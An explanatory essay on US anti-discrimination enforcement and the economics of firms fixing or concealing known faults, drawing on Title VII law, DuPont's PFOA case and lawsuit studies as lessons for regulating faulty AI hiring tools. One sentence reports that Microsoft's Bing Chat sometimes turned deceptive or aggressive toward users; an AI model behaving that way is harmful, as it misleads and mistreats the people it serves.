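# What anti-discrimination enforcement history shows about making firms fix misbehaving AI systems

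## What does discrimination law ask of employers, and who enforces it?

Employment discrimination law in the United States forbids employers to base hiring, pay or promotion decisions on race, sex and certain other traits. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. For six decades federal agencies, courts and private parties have tried to make employers obey it, and researchers have studied which of those efforts worked. This history matters again because many employers now screen applicants with software, some of which rejects applicants from one group more often than those from another.

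Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of past applications, and the screener reproduced the company's old preference for men, according to Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*. It marked down résumés that mentioned a women's sports team or a women's college. Amazon scrapped it in 2017. If the tool had been saving a lot of money and managers had wanted to keep it, someone else would have had to make them fix it. American law gives rejected applicants, government inspectors and outside testers some role in this, but very different powers. A rejected applicant would have had no way of knowing how the screener scored other women. A government inspector with some reason to look could have asked for the company's hiring data. An outside tester could have sent in pairs of matched résumés and counted the replies.

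### Treatment and impact

Title VII covers employers with fifteen or more workers, along with employment agencies and unions. It bars them from refusing to hire, firing or otherwise discriminating against a person because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability discrimination.

Lawyers divide violations into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer takes applications from everyone but hires only white applicants. The worker has to prove that the employer acted because of the trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out a protected group more often, when the needs of the job or business do not justify it. The employer's motives do not matter in a disparate impact case.

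The second idea entered the law through the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Before the Civil Rights Act, Duke Power restricted Black workers at its Dan River plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor department, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the better departments, and it added standardized tests when Title VII took effect in 1965. Willie Griggs and twelve Black coworkers sued. The requirements applied to everybody, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. But in the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had started before the rule were also doing well in those departments.

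The justices ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". He also wrote that an employer who uses one must show that it relates to the job.

Critics say the Court misread the statute. In *Title VII's Classification Bar*, Dan Morenoff (2026), a lawyer who campaigns against disparate-impact liability, points to the Senate debate of 1964. An Illinois official had just barred Motorola from using an aptitude test because fewer Black applicants passed it, and no senator defended that decision. Morenoff says the bill survived only because Senator Everett Dirksen negotiated amendments, one of which added the word "intentionally" to the section on what courts may order. This is a serious argument about what Congress meant in 1964, but it is less persuasive about the law since 1991, when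 Congress wrote a burden of proof for disparate-impact cases into Title VII. Morenoff replies that the 1991 act did not change the prohibitions themselves.

Another, more practical objection is that an employer who fears liability for unequal numbers may start hiring by race to even them out. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took up that objection in June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). But the opinion leaves the statute in place, and private plaintiffs can still sue (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026).

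The 1991 wording in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), sets out how a disparate-impact case proceeds. Title VII created the EEOC. In an example from Brookings, a warehouse requires its workers to lift 50 pounds, and a woman who can't lift that much does not get the job.

She must first show that this particular requirement causes a disparate impact on women. The warehouse must then show that lifting 50 pounds is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", perhaps because its staff move heavy boxes all day. If it succeeds, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the warehouse refuses to adopt. A less discriminatory alternative is another practice (or, with software, another model) that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller gap between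 groups. For example, she might show that employees can use machines to lift the heavy boxes.

Under the statute, a worker ordinarily has to identify the specific practice that causes the harm, which is hard when an employer mixes test scores, interviews and hunches. If she can convince the court that the parts of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis", she may challenge the process as a whole. Congress wrote this exception in 1991 without machine learning in mind, but it seems to fit a model that blends hundreds of inputs into a single score.

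Title VII also limits how an employer may respond to a gap in test results. It forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests, or setting different cutoffs, by race or sex. A firm cannot, for example, add ten points to every woman's score. It has to change what it measures, or how it uses the result, for everyone. If an algorithm's score counts as a test, the ban also rules out what would often be the cheapest way to fix the algorithm.

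Amazon's screener is hard to place in this scheme. Brookings calls it disparate treatment, because the software sorted on indicators of applicants' sex even though Amazon did not expect it to. That is arguable, since nobody at the company seems to have chosen the result. With most models there is even less evidence of intent, and a plaintiff will usually find it easier to compare outcomes than to prove intent.

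### How large a gap counts?

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. An investigator works out the share of each group that the employer selects, then divides the lower share by the higher one. A ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

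Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and a screening tool passes 30 of the women and 50 of the men. The women's selection rate (0.30) divided by the men's (0.50) is 0.6, well short of 0.8. To reach 0.8 with the men's rate unchanged, the tool would have to pass 40 women.

A low ratio does not prove a violation, because the employer can still justify the practice, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that the employer is safe. The rule also ignores how many people applied. If a tool passes 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.6, and luck alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. If it passes three of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio is still 0.6, but luck could easily explain the gap. At a big employer, a tool that passes 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men has a ratio of 0.9, which clears the threshold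 even though 500 fewer women pass and chance could hardly explain the difference. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well.

In 2023 the EEOC issued guidance that applied this framework to algorithmic tools, treating software used to hire, promote or fire as a selection procedure like any other. The Guidelines themselves may not last much longer. The agency has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

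### Who enforces the law?

Most enforcement begins when a worker files a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. The agency receives more than 88,000 charges a year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). At first it could only investigate and mediate, but Congress gave it the power to sue in 1972, a year after *Griggs*. Discrimination suits of all kinds rose from a few hundred a year to 5,000 a year by 1980 (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021, *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*).

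The EEOC can act without a complaint from a victim, because any of its commissioners can file a charge. Since 1966, larger employers have also had to send it yearly counts of their workers by race, sex and type of job, which help it decide where to investigate. (In July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 1 to propose ending those reports.) But most of its work depends on people coming forward.

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which barred companies with federal contracts from discriminating and required them to write affirmative action plans, with goals for hiring and promoting groups underrepresented in their workforces. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) enforced the order by inspecting contractors. *The importance of anti-discrimination enforcement* (Sanchez Cumming, 2021) estimates that these contractors employed about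 a quarter of the American workforce.

The OFCCP's main instrument was the compliance review, in which officials inspected a contractor's hiring, pay and promotion practices without waiting for a complaint. If they found problems, they tried to negotiate a solution, and they could demand new personnel practices and back pay. The threat behind these negotiations was debarment, the loss of the right to hold federal contracts. The government rarely debarred anyone, but Dobbin and Kalev note that the reviews could still frighten corporate compliance officers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which largely ended this part of the system.

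Researchers and civil rights groups can also test an employer through an audit study. They send matched applicants, real or fictitious, who differ only in a protected trait, and compare how many in each group hear back. If 25 of 100 applications under typically white names get a reply, and 20 of 100 under typically Black names do, the contact gap is five percentage points. Testers cannot order an employer to do anything, but they can make a comparison that no single applicant could, and they need neither a complaint nor the employer's permission.

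### A complaint from start to finish

The woman from the warehouse example would first file a written charge, under oath, with the EEOC. She has 180 days from the rejection to do so, or up to 300 if she has first gone to a state or local agency with authority over the matter. The EEOC must notify the warehouse within ten days and then investigates the charge. By statute, it should decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the charge is true within 120 days, "so far as practicable".

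If the agency finds no reasonable cause, it dismisses the charge. If it does find cause, it has to try conciliation before it can go to court. Conciliation is a private negotiation over what the employer will change and pay. Anyone who makes the talks public without the parties' written consent risks a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. This secrecy may make it easier for a firm to concede a fault, but it also means that other women whom the warehouse turned away may never learn about the fault.

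The EEOC may sue once thirty days have passed without an agreement it can accept. If the employer is a state or local government, the case goes to the Attorney General instead. In recent years, only about 0.2 percent of charges have led to a suit by the EEOC. Far more often, the worker gets a notice of her right to sue and has 90 days to file her own case, if she can find a lawyer to take it.

Suits that get this far often settle. When the EEOC is the plaintiff, the settlement is commonly a consent decree, which the judge enters as a court order and can enforce for a set term. If the warehouse breaks its promises during that term, the agency can go back to the same judge instead of starting again.

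Dobbin and Kalev cite a count of settlements that EEOC lawyers negotiated, in which 88 percent required the employer to post an equal opportunity policy and 87 percent required training. A settlement with only those terms would not change the 50-pound rule.

Dobbin and Kalev report an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of full-time Black workers who say they have experienced discrimination on the job have filed a charge. Fewer than 3 in 100 of those who filed got even a nominally favorable outcome, which is less than 3 in 10,000 of all those who say they experienced discrimination. These rates are based on workers' own accounts, and a court would not find a violation in every case, so the rate for provable discrimination is probably higher. It would have to be far higher to make a complaint likely. Fear of retaliation is one reason workers don't file. *Under the Radar* (Knight, Dobbin and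 Kalev, 2022) points out that nearly 60 percent of the 67,448 charges the EEOC received in 2020 included an allegation of retaliation.

### Why this history bears on AI

The employers in these cases share some problems with the firms that now run faulty AI systems. One is that the fault is statistical, so someone has to collect many decisions and compare rates to show it. No single rejection at Dan River proved that the diploma rule was discriminatory, and no single low score from Amazon's screener would have proved much either.

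Workers and applicants are badly placed to show discrimination because they know only their own results, while the employer holds everyone else's. Software can make this worse. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, warns that AI systems can turn down qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she proposes holding the software to the 1964 law's test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

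The fault is also part of a routine. Once Duke Power had its diploma rule, a clerk could exclude Black workers just by checking a form, and nobody had to make a further decision. A deployed model needs even less human involvement, and it can apply the same mistake to every applicant at every firm that uses it.

Fixing a hiring practice can also be expensive. An employer may be able to drop a bad requirement cheaply, but it still has to choose among applicants somehow, and designing and validating a better test takes time and money. Fixing an AI system can require engineering and retraining, cause delays, and make predictions less accurate. Amazon avoided this by giving up its screener, which a firm can do when it doesn't need the tool. Repair in the stricter sense means removing the fault while keeping the system in use, and a firm can pay damages to everyone the fault has harmed without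 doing that.

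## When does it pay a firm to leave a known fault in place?

Paying damages can be cheaper for a firm than repairing a system, and economists have a simple way to work out when. It goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. *Crime and Punishment* lists discrimination against minorities among the activities that modern states restrict. In Becker's analysis, the public can discourage an offense by spending more on catching offenders or by punishing them more heavily.

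### The repair condition

Let p be the chance, in any one year, that someone catches the fault and the firm is liable for it. Let F be the sanction it then pays, and T the number of years it still plans to use the system. Over that time it expects to pay p × F × T. Let R be the repair cost, meaning everything the firm gives up to remove the fault, including lost accuracy and delay. A firm that counts only money leaves the fault alone when

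pFT < R

A hypothetical employer has a résumé screener that marks down women, and it wants to use the screener for four more years. A repair would cost $8 million, and a finding of liability would cost $20 million. If p, the yearly chance of being found liable, is 5 percent, the expected penalty is 0.05 × $20 million × 4, or $4 million, and the employer saves $4 million on average by doing nothing. If p is 15 percent, the expected penalty is $12 million, which is more than the repair would cost. The employer breaks even at 10 percent.

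Multiplying by T assumes that the employer might have to pay more than once. If it would pay at most once, the expected penalties fall to about $3.7 million and $9.6 million, and neither decision changes.

Part of R may also grow with time. Suppose the $8 million consists of $2 million for retraining the model and $1.5 million a year in lost savings, because the repaired model predicts less well. At p = 5 percent, the employer expects to pay $1 million a year in penalties, which is less than the lost savings alone. The repair would therefore cost more than it saved, however long the employer kept the screener.

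### DuPont's choice in 1984

Outsiders rarely see the documents they would need to do this calculation for a real firm, but lawsuits brought out thousands of them from the chemical company DuPont. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct the company's decision about PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. The case involves pollution rather than discrimination, but DuPont knew about the fault and had a price for fixing it.

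By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. That year its employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. Executives met to consider giving up the chemical or burning its waste, but they kept using PFOA as before and doubled production.

According to a memo from the meeting, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to a total of $18.8 million in 1984 values. DuPont eventually agreed to fines and settlements worth more than $1.1 billion, but most of that came in 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 percent a year, the Treasury bill rate at the time, it was worth only about $100 million. So even executives who foresaw the whole bill could have expected to save money by not building the incinerator, if they put the overall chance of paying below 19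 percent.

Shapira and Zingales think the perceived chance was lower than that, because DuPont's opponents were lucky in several ways. Their lawyer normally defended chemical companies and came to the case through a family connection. DuPont's managers had written unguarded emails. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers also spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had even odds, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

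This is the weakest step in the argument. Someone could have caught DuPont another way, and an executive in 1984 would have been guessing at the chance of any large payout, not of this particular one. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) briefly let chemical companies report risks late without the full penalty. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Many firms had evidently been withholding information without much fear of the consequences.

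Delay can also change the invented employer's decision. At p = 15 percent, it expected to pay $12 million in penalties, so it chose to repair the fault. If each payment came five years later and the employer discounted at 10 percent a year, the same penalties would be worth about $7.5 million today, and it would leave the fault in place.

The 19 percent figure also leaves out reputational damage. Bad publicity can drive away customers and recruits, which in effect adds to F. Shapira and Zingales argue that this threat deters firms when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The harm from a biased screener seems closer to the second kind, since the people it rejects are scattered and don't know why they were rejected.

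Managers also have their own motives. DuPont's top executives held stock options, and many of its directors had bonuses that depended on earnings. By the time the story broke, the people involved in the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press. If a manager expects to change jobs in two years, a repair would come out of this year's budget, while much of the expected penalty would fall on a successor. Other managers will repair a fault at a loss because they don't want to treat people unfairly, and pFT has no term for that motive.

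### After the fine

Suppose the invented employer left the fault alone, and after two years a court makes it pay $20 million. The screener has two years of use left. A repair cannot recover the $20 million, so an employer that counts only money should compare the repair's $8 million cost with what it may still have to pay. If the judgment settles every claim about the screener, the employer will owe nothing more, and a repair would save it no money. If new plaintiffs can sue, and publicity has raised p to 15 percent, the employer expects to pay 0.15 × $20 million × 2, or $6 million, which is still less than the cost of the repair.

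If p and F are high enough, the threat of a fine can lead a firm to repair a fault before anyone catches it. Once the firm has paid for past harm, it needs another reason to repair. A continuing penalty can provide one, but only if someone is likely enough to come back and check. Suppose the court also charges the employer $10 million for every year in which an inspector finds the fault still there. If the inspector has a 50 percent chance each year of re-testing the screener and finding the fault, the employer expects to pay $10 million over two years, so it makes the repair. If the chance is 10 percent, it expects to pay $2 million and leaves the fault in place.

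A consent decree can act as a continuing sanction while it lasts, but only if its terms address the fault itself and not just training and posted policies. Liability for each newly rejected applicant is another, though it depends on those applicants finding out and suing. How much real suits have changed employers' hiring is an empirical question, but this arithmetic gives no reason to expect a large payment alone to change it.

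### Cheaper ways out

A firm facing a high expected penalty has options other than repairing the system or doing nothing. The table uses invented figures for the same employer, with p at 15 percent, four years of use left, and savings of $2.5 million a year from the screener.

| Option | Assumption | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault | $20 million sanction | $12 million |
| Restrict the screener to half the jobs | Half the savings lost, sanction halved | $11 million |
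| Withdraw the screener | All the savings lost | $10 million |
| Repair it | Fault gone | $8 million |
| Conceal the fault | p falls to 4 percent, sanction doubles | $6.4 million |
| Patch the cases that testers use | Patch costs $0.5 million, p falls to 3 percent | $2.9 million |

A firm can withdraw the software instead of repairing it, as Amazon did. Withdrawal costs less than repair here if the screener saves less than $2 million a year. It ends the harm the software does, but the managers who take over the screening may have the same biases.

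Restricting a system can protect some people and leave others exposed. DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA during pregnancy, and two of the babies were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not warn the people living nearby.

Patching is attractive when the firm can predict the next test. The employer could delete the word "women's" from every résumé before scoring it. The screener would then pass a test based on that word but still give women lower scores because of other details that correlate with sex. If the inspector uses fresh cases each time, p goes back to 15 percent and the patch saves the firm nothing.

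DuPont was methodical about concealment. It numbered the copies of a 1994 memo to executives about PFOA's effects and required the recipients to return them for shredding. A company lawyer held workshops on how to avoid creating a paper trail. Chemical companies have also paid victims more for agreeing to strict confidentiality, which keeps other victims from learning that they have a claim.

An AI firm may not need to go that far, because outsiders often can't tell what went wrong unless the firm explains it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned deceptive or aggressive toward its users. Microsoft never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Users had already seen the behavior, so this was silence rather than concealment, but it left other people with less information when they tested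 similar systems.

Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier sanctions may give companies more reason to suppress information. Whether they do depends on how well the suppression works. If every sanction in the table doubled, concealment would cost the employer $12.8 million, and repair would be the better choice. But if hiding the fault also cut p to 1 percent, concealment would cost only $3.2 million, even with the doubled sanctions.

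### Why a firm may prefer not to test

A firm that never tests its system has no test results to conceal. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects further, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

The Coors Brewing Company investigated its own brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapor. Colorado's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, based on what Coors had disclosed. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the agency would never have known about the violations otherwise. A test also leaves reports and emails that an opponent can demand in court, and an employee who has seen the results may talk.

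In terms of the repair condition, let p₀ be the yearly chance of liability for a fault the firm has never tested for, and let p₁ be the higher chance once a test has found the fault and the firm has left it in place. A firm that stays ignorant expects to pay p₀FT. A firm that tests and finds the fault expects to pay either R or p₁FT, whichever is lower. If R is more than p₀FT, both options cost more than staying ignorant, so the firm prefers not to test even when the test is free.

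Suppose p₀ is 5 percent and p₁ is 15 percent for the invented employer. If the screener is faulty and the employer never looks, it expects to pay $4 million in penalties. If it looks and finds the fault, it would expect to pay $12 million for leaving the fault in place, so it repairs the screener for $8 million instead. The employer therefore expects to save $4 million by not looking.

A cheap repair changes this. If R were $2 million and the screener had an even chance of being faulty, the employer would pay up to $1 million for a test, half the $2 million it would save by repairing a fault it found.

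Pfaff and Sanchirico show that raising fines to allow for the low chance of detection can still leave firms with no reason to look for faults. In one of their examples, a regulator has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation if the firm has investigated and a 15 percent chance if it hasn't. If the violation does $10 million of harm, the regulator sets the fine at about $33 million, so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay $10 million and will make any repair that costs less. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $5 million, so it has no reason to look for a fault that would cost $7 million to fix, even though fixing it would leave society $3 million better off.

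Investigating also makes the firm more likely to pay for harms that would cost too much to fix. A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it failed to make a worthwhile repair, would remove that risk but would not change the $5 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine firms less if they had investigated, whether or not they fixed what they found, which is one form of legal protection for self-testing.

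Forcing firms to publish what they find can also discourage them from looking. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what the firm knows. But firms learn more when they don't have to disclose bad news, so voluntary disclosure is better for society in some cases. In the 2006 version, they find the same under negligence. They also find that firms don't mind revealing the risk under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm however careful it was.

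That last result looks more hopeful than Pfaff and Sanchirico's. They find that firms test too little even under strict liability, because investigating makes a firm easier to catch. They are probably closer to the truth for hiring tools, because an audit report showing that women pass at 60 percent of the men's rate would be very useful to a plaintiff. An employer that hasn't tested its tool can still be liable for disparate impact, but not having tested helps it, because the plaintiff then has to produce the numbers.

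### How the damages caps lower F

Under Title VII, an employer that knows about a fault can also face a larger penalty. A plaintiff can win punitive damages only by showing that the employer acted "with malice or with reckless indifference" to her rights. This is easier to prove if the employer read a test report showing a fault in its screener and did nothing.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 limits the damages a plaintiff can win with that proof. The limits, set out in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, apply to each plaintiff and depend on how many employees the firm has.

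| Employees | Most that one plaintiff can receive |
|---|---|
| 15 to 100 | $50,000 |
| 101 to 200 | $100,000 |
| 201 to 500 | $200,000 |
| More than 500 | $300,000 |

Each cap covers punitive damages together with compensation for emotional pain, future financial losses and similar harm. The caps don't apply to back pay, the interest on it, or claims under section 1981, an older statute that covers intentional race discrimination. A Black applicant rejected because of race may therefore be able to recover far more than a white woman the same employer rejected because of her sex.

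The judge does not tell the jury about the caps. A jury awarded $36 million in punitive damages and $75,000 in compensation to a deaf truck driver whom Werner Enterprises had refused to hire, in a disability case under the same limits. The judge cut the total to $300,000 and added $35,682 in lost wages, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Karla Gilbride, then the EEOC's general counsel, pointed out that this was less than 1 percent of what the jury intended, and said the caps were too low to deter employers. The top limit is the same for a company with 501 workers as for Omni Hotels, which has about 20,000, as NWLC's *Damage Caps Make It Too Cheap for Employers to Discriminate* notes. (NWLC, the National Women's Law Center, campaigns against the caps.)

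For the invented employer, each successful plaintiff adds at most $300,000 in capped damages. Even if one plaintiff a year were certain to win the maximum for four years, the damages would total $1.2 million, while the repair would cost $8 million. Capped damages alone would reach the $20 million sanction only if 67 women proved intentional discrimination and nearly all of them won the maximum.

Most complaints about algorithms would not lead to punitive damages or compensation for emotional harm, because the statute allows these only for intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can get back pay, and the court can order the employer to change the practice. Back pay can still add up in a large group case. If the screener cost 400 women an average of $50,000 each in wages, the employer would owe $20 million. In a smaller case, the order may matter much more than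 the money, if someone checks that the employer obeys it.

### Can the penalty be too high?

Fixing some faults costs more than the harm they do. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, society is better off if firms leave those faults alone, and the right expected penalty equals the harm. If the expected penalty is higher, a firm may pay for a repair that isn't worth making, or give up a system that does more good than harm.

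Shapira and Zingales estimate that Teflon made with PFOA was worth about $1.1 billion in profits to DuPont, at 1984 values, and that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm to people's health. On those figures, a penalty that made DuPont give up PFOA would have destroyed more value than it saved, while an $18.8 million incinerator would have kept nearly all of the benefit. But the health estimate is deliberately low. It counts only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out all environmental damage, so the case for keeping PFOA may have been much weaker than these figures suggest.

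Courts and inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose an employer's screener has no unlawful fault, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that a court wrongly finds one and imposes a $20 million sanction. Over four years, the expected cost is $1.6 million. If the screener would save the employer less than that, the employer drops it, because no repair could lower the risk. If its managers go back to reading résumés themselves, they may treat women worse than the software did, and in a way that is harder to measure.

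Under discrimination law, an employer can't defend deliberately treating women worse by showing that it was profitable. In disparate impact cases, however, courts give some weight to the employer's needs under the business necessity test.

The danger depends on the size of the likely sanction. A large employer that stands to lose $300,000 plus wages to one plaintiff is unlikely to give up software that saves it millions. A group claim for back pay, or an uncapped claim under section 1981, could lead a firm to give up the software, particularly a smaller firm that can't tell in advance whether a court would accept its screener.

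## Did being sued change what employers did?

A payment that settles every claim gives a firm little reason to change afterwards, but a suit can also bring publicity, a court order and a greater chance of further suits. To see what effect suits had, researchers have mostly compared the makeup of employers' workforces before and after a suit, using the yearly counts that larger employers send to the EEOC.

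Those counts measure things like the share of a company's managers who are Black women, not discrimination itself. An employer can raise that share by recruiting more widely while keeping a biased test, and an employer that drops the test in a year with no vacancies will show no change. A rise after a suit is a hopeful sign, but it doesn't prove that the employer fixed anything.

Employers that face suits are unusual. Dougal, Griffin and Hutton (2026), in *Workplace discrimination lawsuits against U.S. public corporations*, matched federal employment discrimination suits from 1992 to 2018 to about 11,000 companies. Roughly 73 percent of the companies faced no suits. The 100 companies with the most suits accounted for 49 percent of the total but employed only 24 percent of the workers. A simple comparison of sued and unsued firms would therefore confuse the effect of a suit with the effect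 of whatever made the firm likely to be sued.

The better studies therefore compare each workplace with itself before and after the suit, and subtract the changes that all workplaces went through in the same year. This method, called establishment and year fixed effects, removes lasting differences between workplaces, such as location, but doesn't account for other things that change around the time of the suit. For example, a new chief executive who promotes many women and also fires many people could raise both the share of women and the number of suits.

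### A small gain with each suit

The longest record comes from *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006), which also covers government inspections. Kalev and Dobbin surveyed human resources managers in 2002 and matched their answers with workforce reports from 814 workplaces, going back as far as 1971. Two thirds of the employers had faced a discrimination suit, and half of those had faced six or more.

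Kalev and Dobbin report their results as changes in log odds because the groups start from very different levels. If a share p of managers are white women, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b. When b is small, the odds change by about 100b percent, so a coefficient of 0.016 raises them by about 1.6 percent. In a workplace where 15 percent of managers are white women, this raises the odds from 0.1765 to 0.1793 and the share to 15.2 percent.

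The estimated effect of each suit an employer faces is 0.016 for white women, 0.020 for Black women and 0.019 for Black men. These estimates barely change when the model allows for the decade of the first suit, which is why Kalev and Dobbin call the effect of lawsuits stable.

The first suit also has a separate effect, which added 0.068 for white women but subtracted 0.031 for Black men. For an employer with six suits, the combined effects would raise white women's share of management from 15 percent to about 17.2 percent. Black men's share would rise from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent, or about one more Black man for every 500 managers.

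The result was worse for Black men at employers first sued in the 1980s, where the first suit lowered the log odds for Black men in management by 0.122 in the 1990s. Each suit added 0.025 in the same model, so it took five suits to make up the loss.

Kalev and Dobbin checked for hidden causes, such as the new chief executive, by looking for changes two and three years before the first suit, and found none. The dating of later suits is a bigger weakness. Human resources managers could not reliably date any suit after the first, so Kalev and Dobbin spaced the rest evenly between the first suit and the survey. For an employer with many suits, the count therefore rises steadily until 2002. If such employers were promoting more women and Black workers every year for some other reason, the model would show that trend as an effect of the suits.

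### Large firms and their headquarters

Knight and colleagues used court records, which gave them better dates. They studied suits that the EEOC filed between October 1997 and September 2006 and in which the workers won some relief. About 80 percent of these ended in consent decrees, 16 percent in settlements out of court and 3 percent in judgments. After dropping firms with extreme swings in size or makeup, they had 632 firms with 87,051 workplaces, and they followed the firms' managers from 1987 to 2012.

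Across all these workplaces, each of the six non-white groups that Knight and colleagues studied gained in its share of managers, by 0.06 to 0.09 in log odds. White women did not gain, and white men gained slightly. These figures are rough. The eight groups already made up 99 percent of managers, and the estimates imply that their combined share rose by nearly two percentage points, which would put it above 100 percent. This can happen because Knight and colleagues ran a separate model for each group, so the estimated gains and losses don't have to balance.

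The results also differed greatly by firm size, which the average doesn't show. In the quarter of firms with the most employees (18,439 and up), all six non-white groups gained share in management. In the two middle quarters, no group of women or non-white men had a significant change in share. In the smallest quarter, with 65 to 706 employees, white men gained share while Hispanic women, Black men and Asian American women lost it.

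Within the largest firms, the change was much bigger at headquarters than at other workplaces. The table shows each group's share of managers before a suit and the model's predicted share afterwards.

| Group | Headquarters | Other workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 1.3% to 2.4% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Black men | 1.8% to 2.7% | 4.1% to 4.5% |
| Asian American men | 1.2% to 2.7% | 1.0% to 1.1% |
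| Hispanic women | 0.7% to 1.5% | 1.6% to 1.7% |
| Black women | 1.8% to 3.1% | 3.0% to 3.2% |
| Asian American women | 0.7% to 1.9% | 0.6% to 0.6% |

The six groups' combined share of managers rose from 7.5 to 14.3 percent at headquarters. At other workplaces it rose from 13.6 to 14.7 percent, or about a quarter of a manager in an average team of 23. But the largest firms had about 300 workplaces each, so these small increases may add up to more managers than the large increase at headquarters.

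Knight and colleagues attribute the pattern to visibility. Reporters, investors, activists and regulators watch large firms more closely than small ones, and headquarters more closely than distant branches. In the repair condition, a closely watched firm has a higher p after the suit than before. This is plausible, but the study uses size as a stand-in for attention, and large firms also have more lawyers, more specialized personnel staff and more vacancies to fill.

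The headquarters result also needs caution because the model may count some improvement that would have happened anyway as an effect of the suit. The table shows that headquarters started far behind the branches, so they could have been catching up already. The year effects in each model cover every workplace in a size group, and among the largest firms only about one workplace in 400 is a headquarters, so they mostly reflect trends at other workplaces. The sample also has no unsued headquarters for comparison. The results were similar when Knight and colleagues limited the follow-up to three or five years after the case ended, so slow catching up probably isn't the whole explanation.

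At headquarters, the subject of the suit made little difference. White women's share of management also rose after race cases brought by Black workers, and Black and Hispanic men's share also rose after sex cases. This suggests that the firms were making a general effort to diversify management, since fixing only the practice in the complaint should have helped mainly the group it had hurt.

Of the 172 cases against the largest firms, 116 required money and 112 required changes in policy, with most of these requiring both. The court docket showed neither in the other 48. Headquarters became more diverse in both groups, so the settlement terms did not seem to matter there. At the firms' other workplaces, non-white managers gained only when the settlement included money or a policy change. The analysis combines money and policy changes, so it can't show which helped, and the group with neither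 is small.

All 632 firms gave the workers something. Knight and colleagues found a similar pattern, with weaker effects, in a much smaller set of cases where the workers got nothing.

### Resistance and retaliation

The small-firm results are closer to what managers tell researchers. For *Rights on Trial* (2017), Ellen Berrey, Robert Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen interviewed people on both sides of discrimination suits. Knight and colleagues use those interviews to explain why firms resist. A defense lawyer said that her clients wanted "to continue doing business in the way that they wanted to do business", and that they had succeeded. A company lawyer said employers were confident that discrimination was rare and that the cases had no merit. Some managers admitted a failure, but more blamed the worker or the worker's lawyer.

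Lynn Wooten and Erika James (2004) studied companies' responses to discrimination suits and found that many had faced several without changing their practices. As Kalev and Dobbin summarize it, leaders defended their routines, treated the complaint as a one-off and tried to beat the lawsuit. Managers who think the plaintiff is the problem have no reason to examine their hiring test, so a firm can go through a suit, and even lose it, without learning what went wrong. Interviews and case studies can't establish how common this is, and some of the claims that managers dismissed may have been weak.

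Most firms had a chance to learn of the problem before they were sued. Dougal and colleagues read the complaints in a large subset of their cases, and 79 percent of the workers said they had first raised the problem inside the company. In 56 percent of the complaints, the worker alleged retaliation. Complaints give only the worker's side, but these fit with other evidence. Reginald Byron (2010) examined more than 11,000 discrimination cases in Ohio and found that employers commonly fired the worker, in some cases for having filed the charge.

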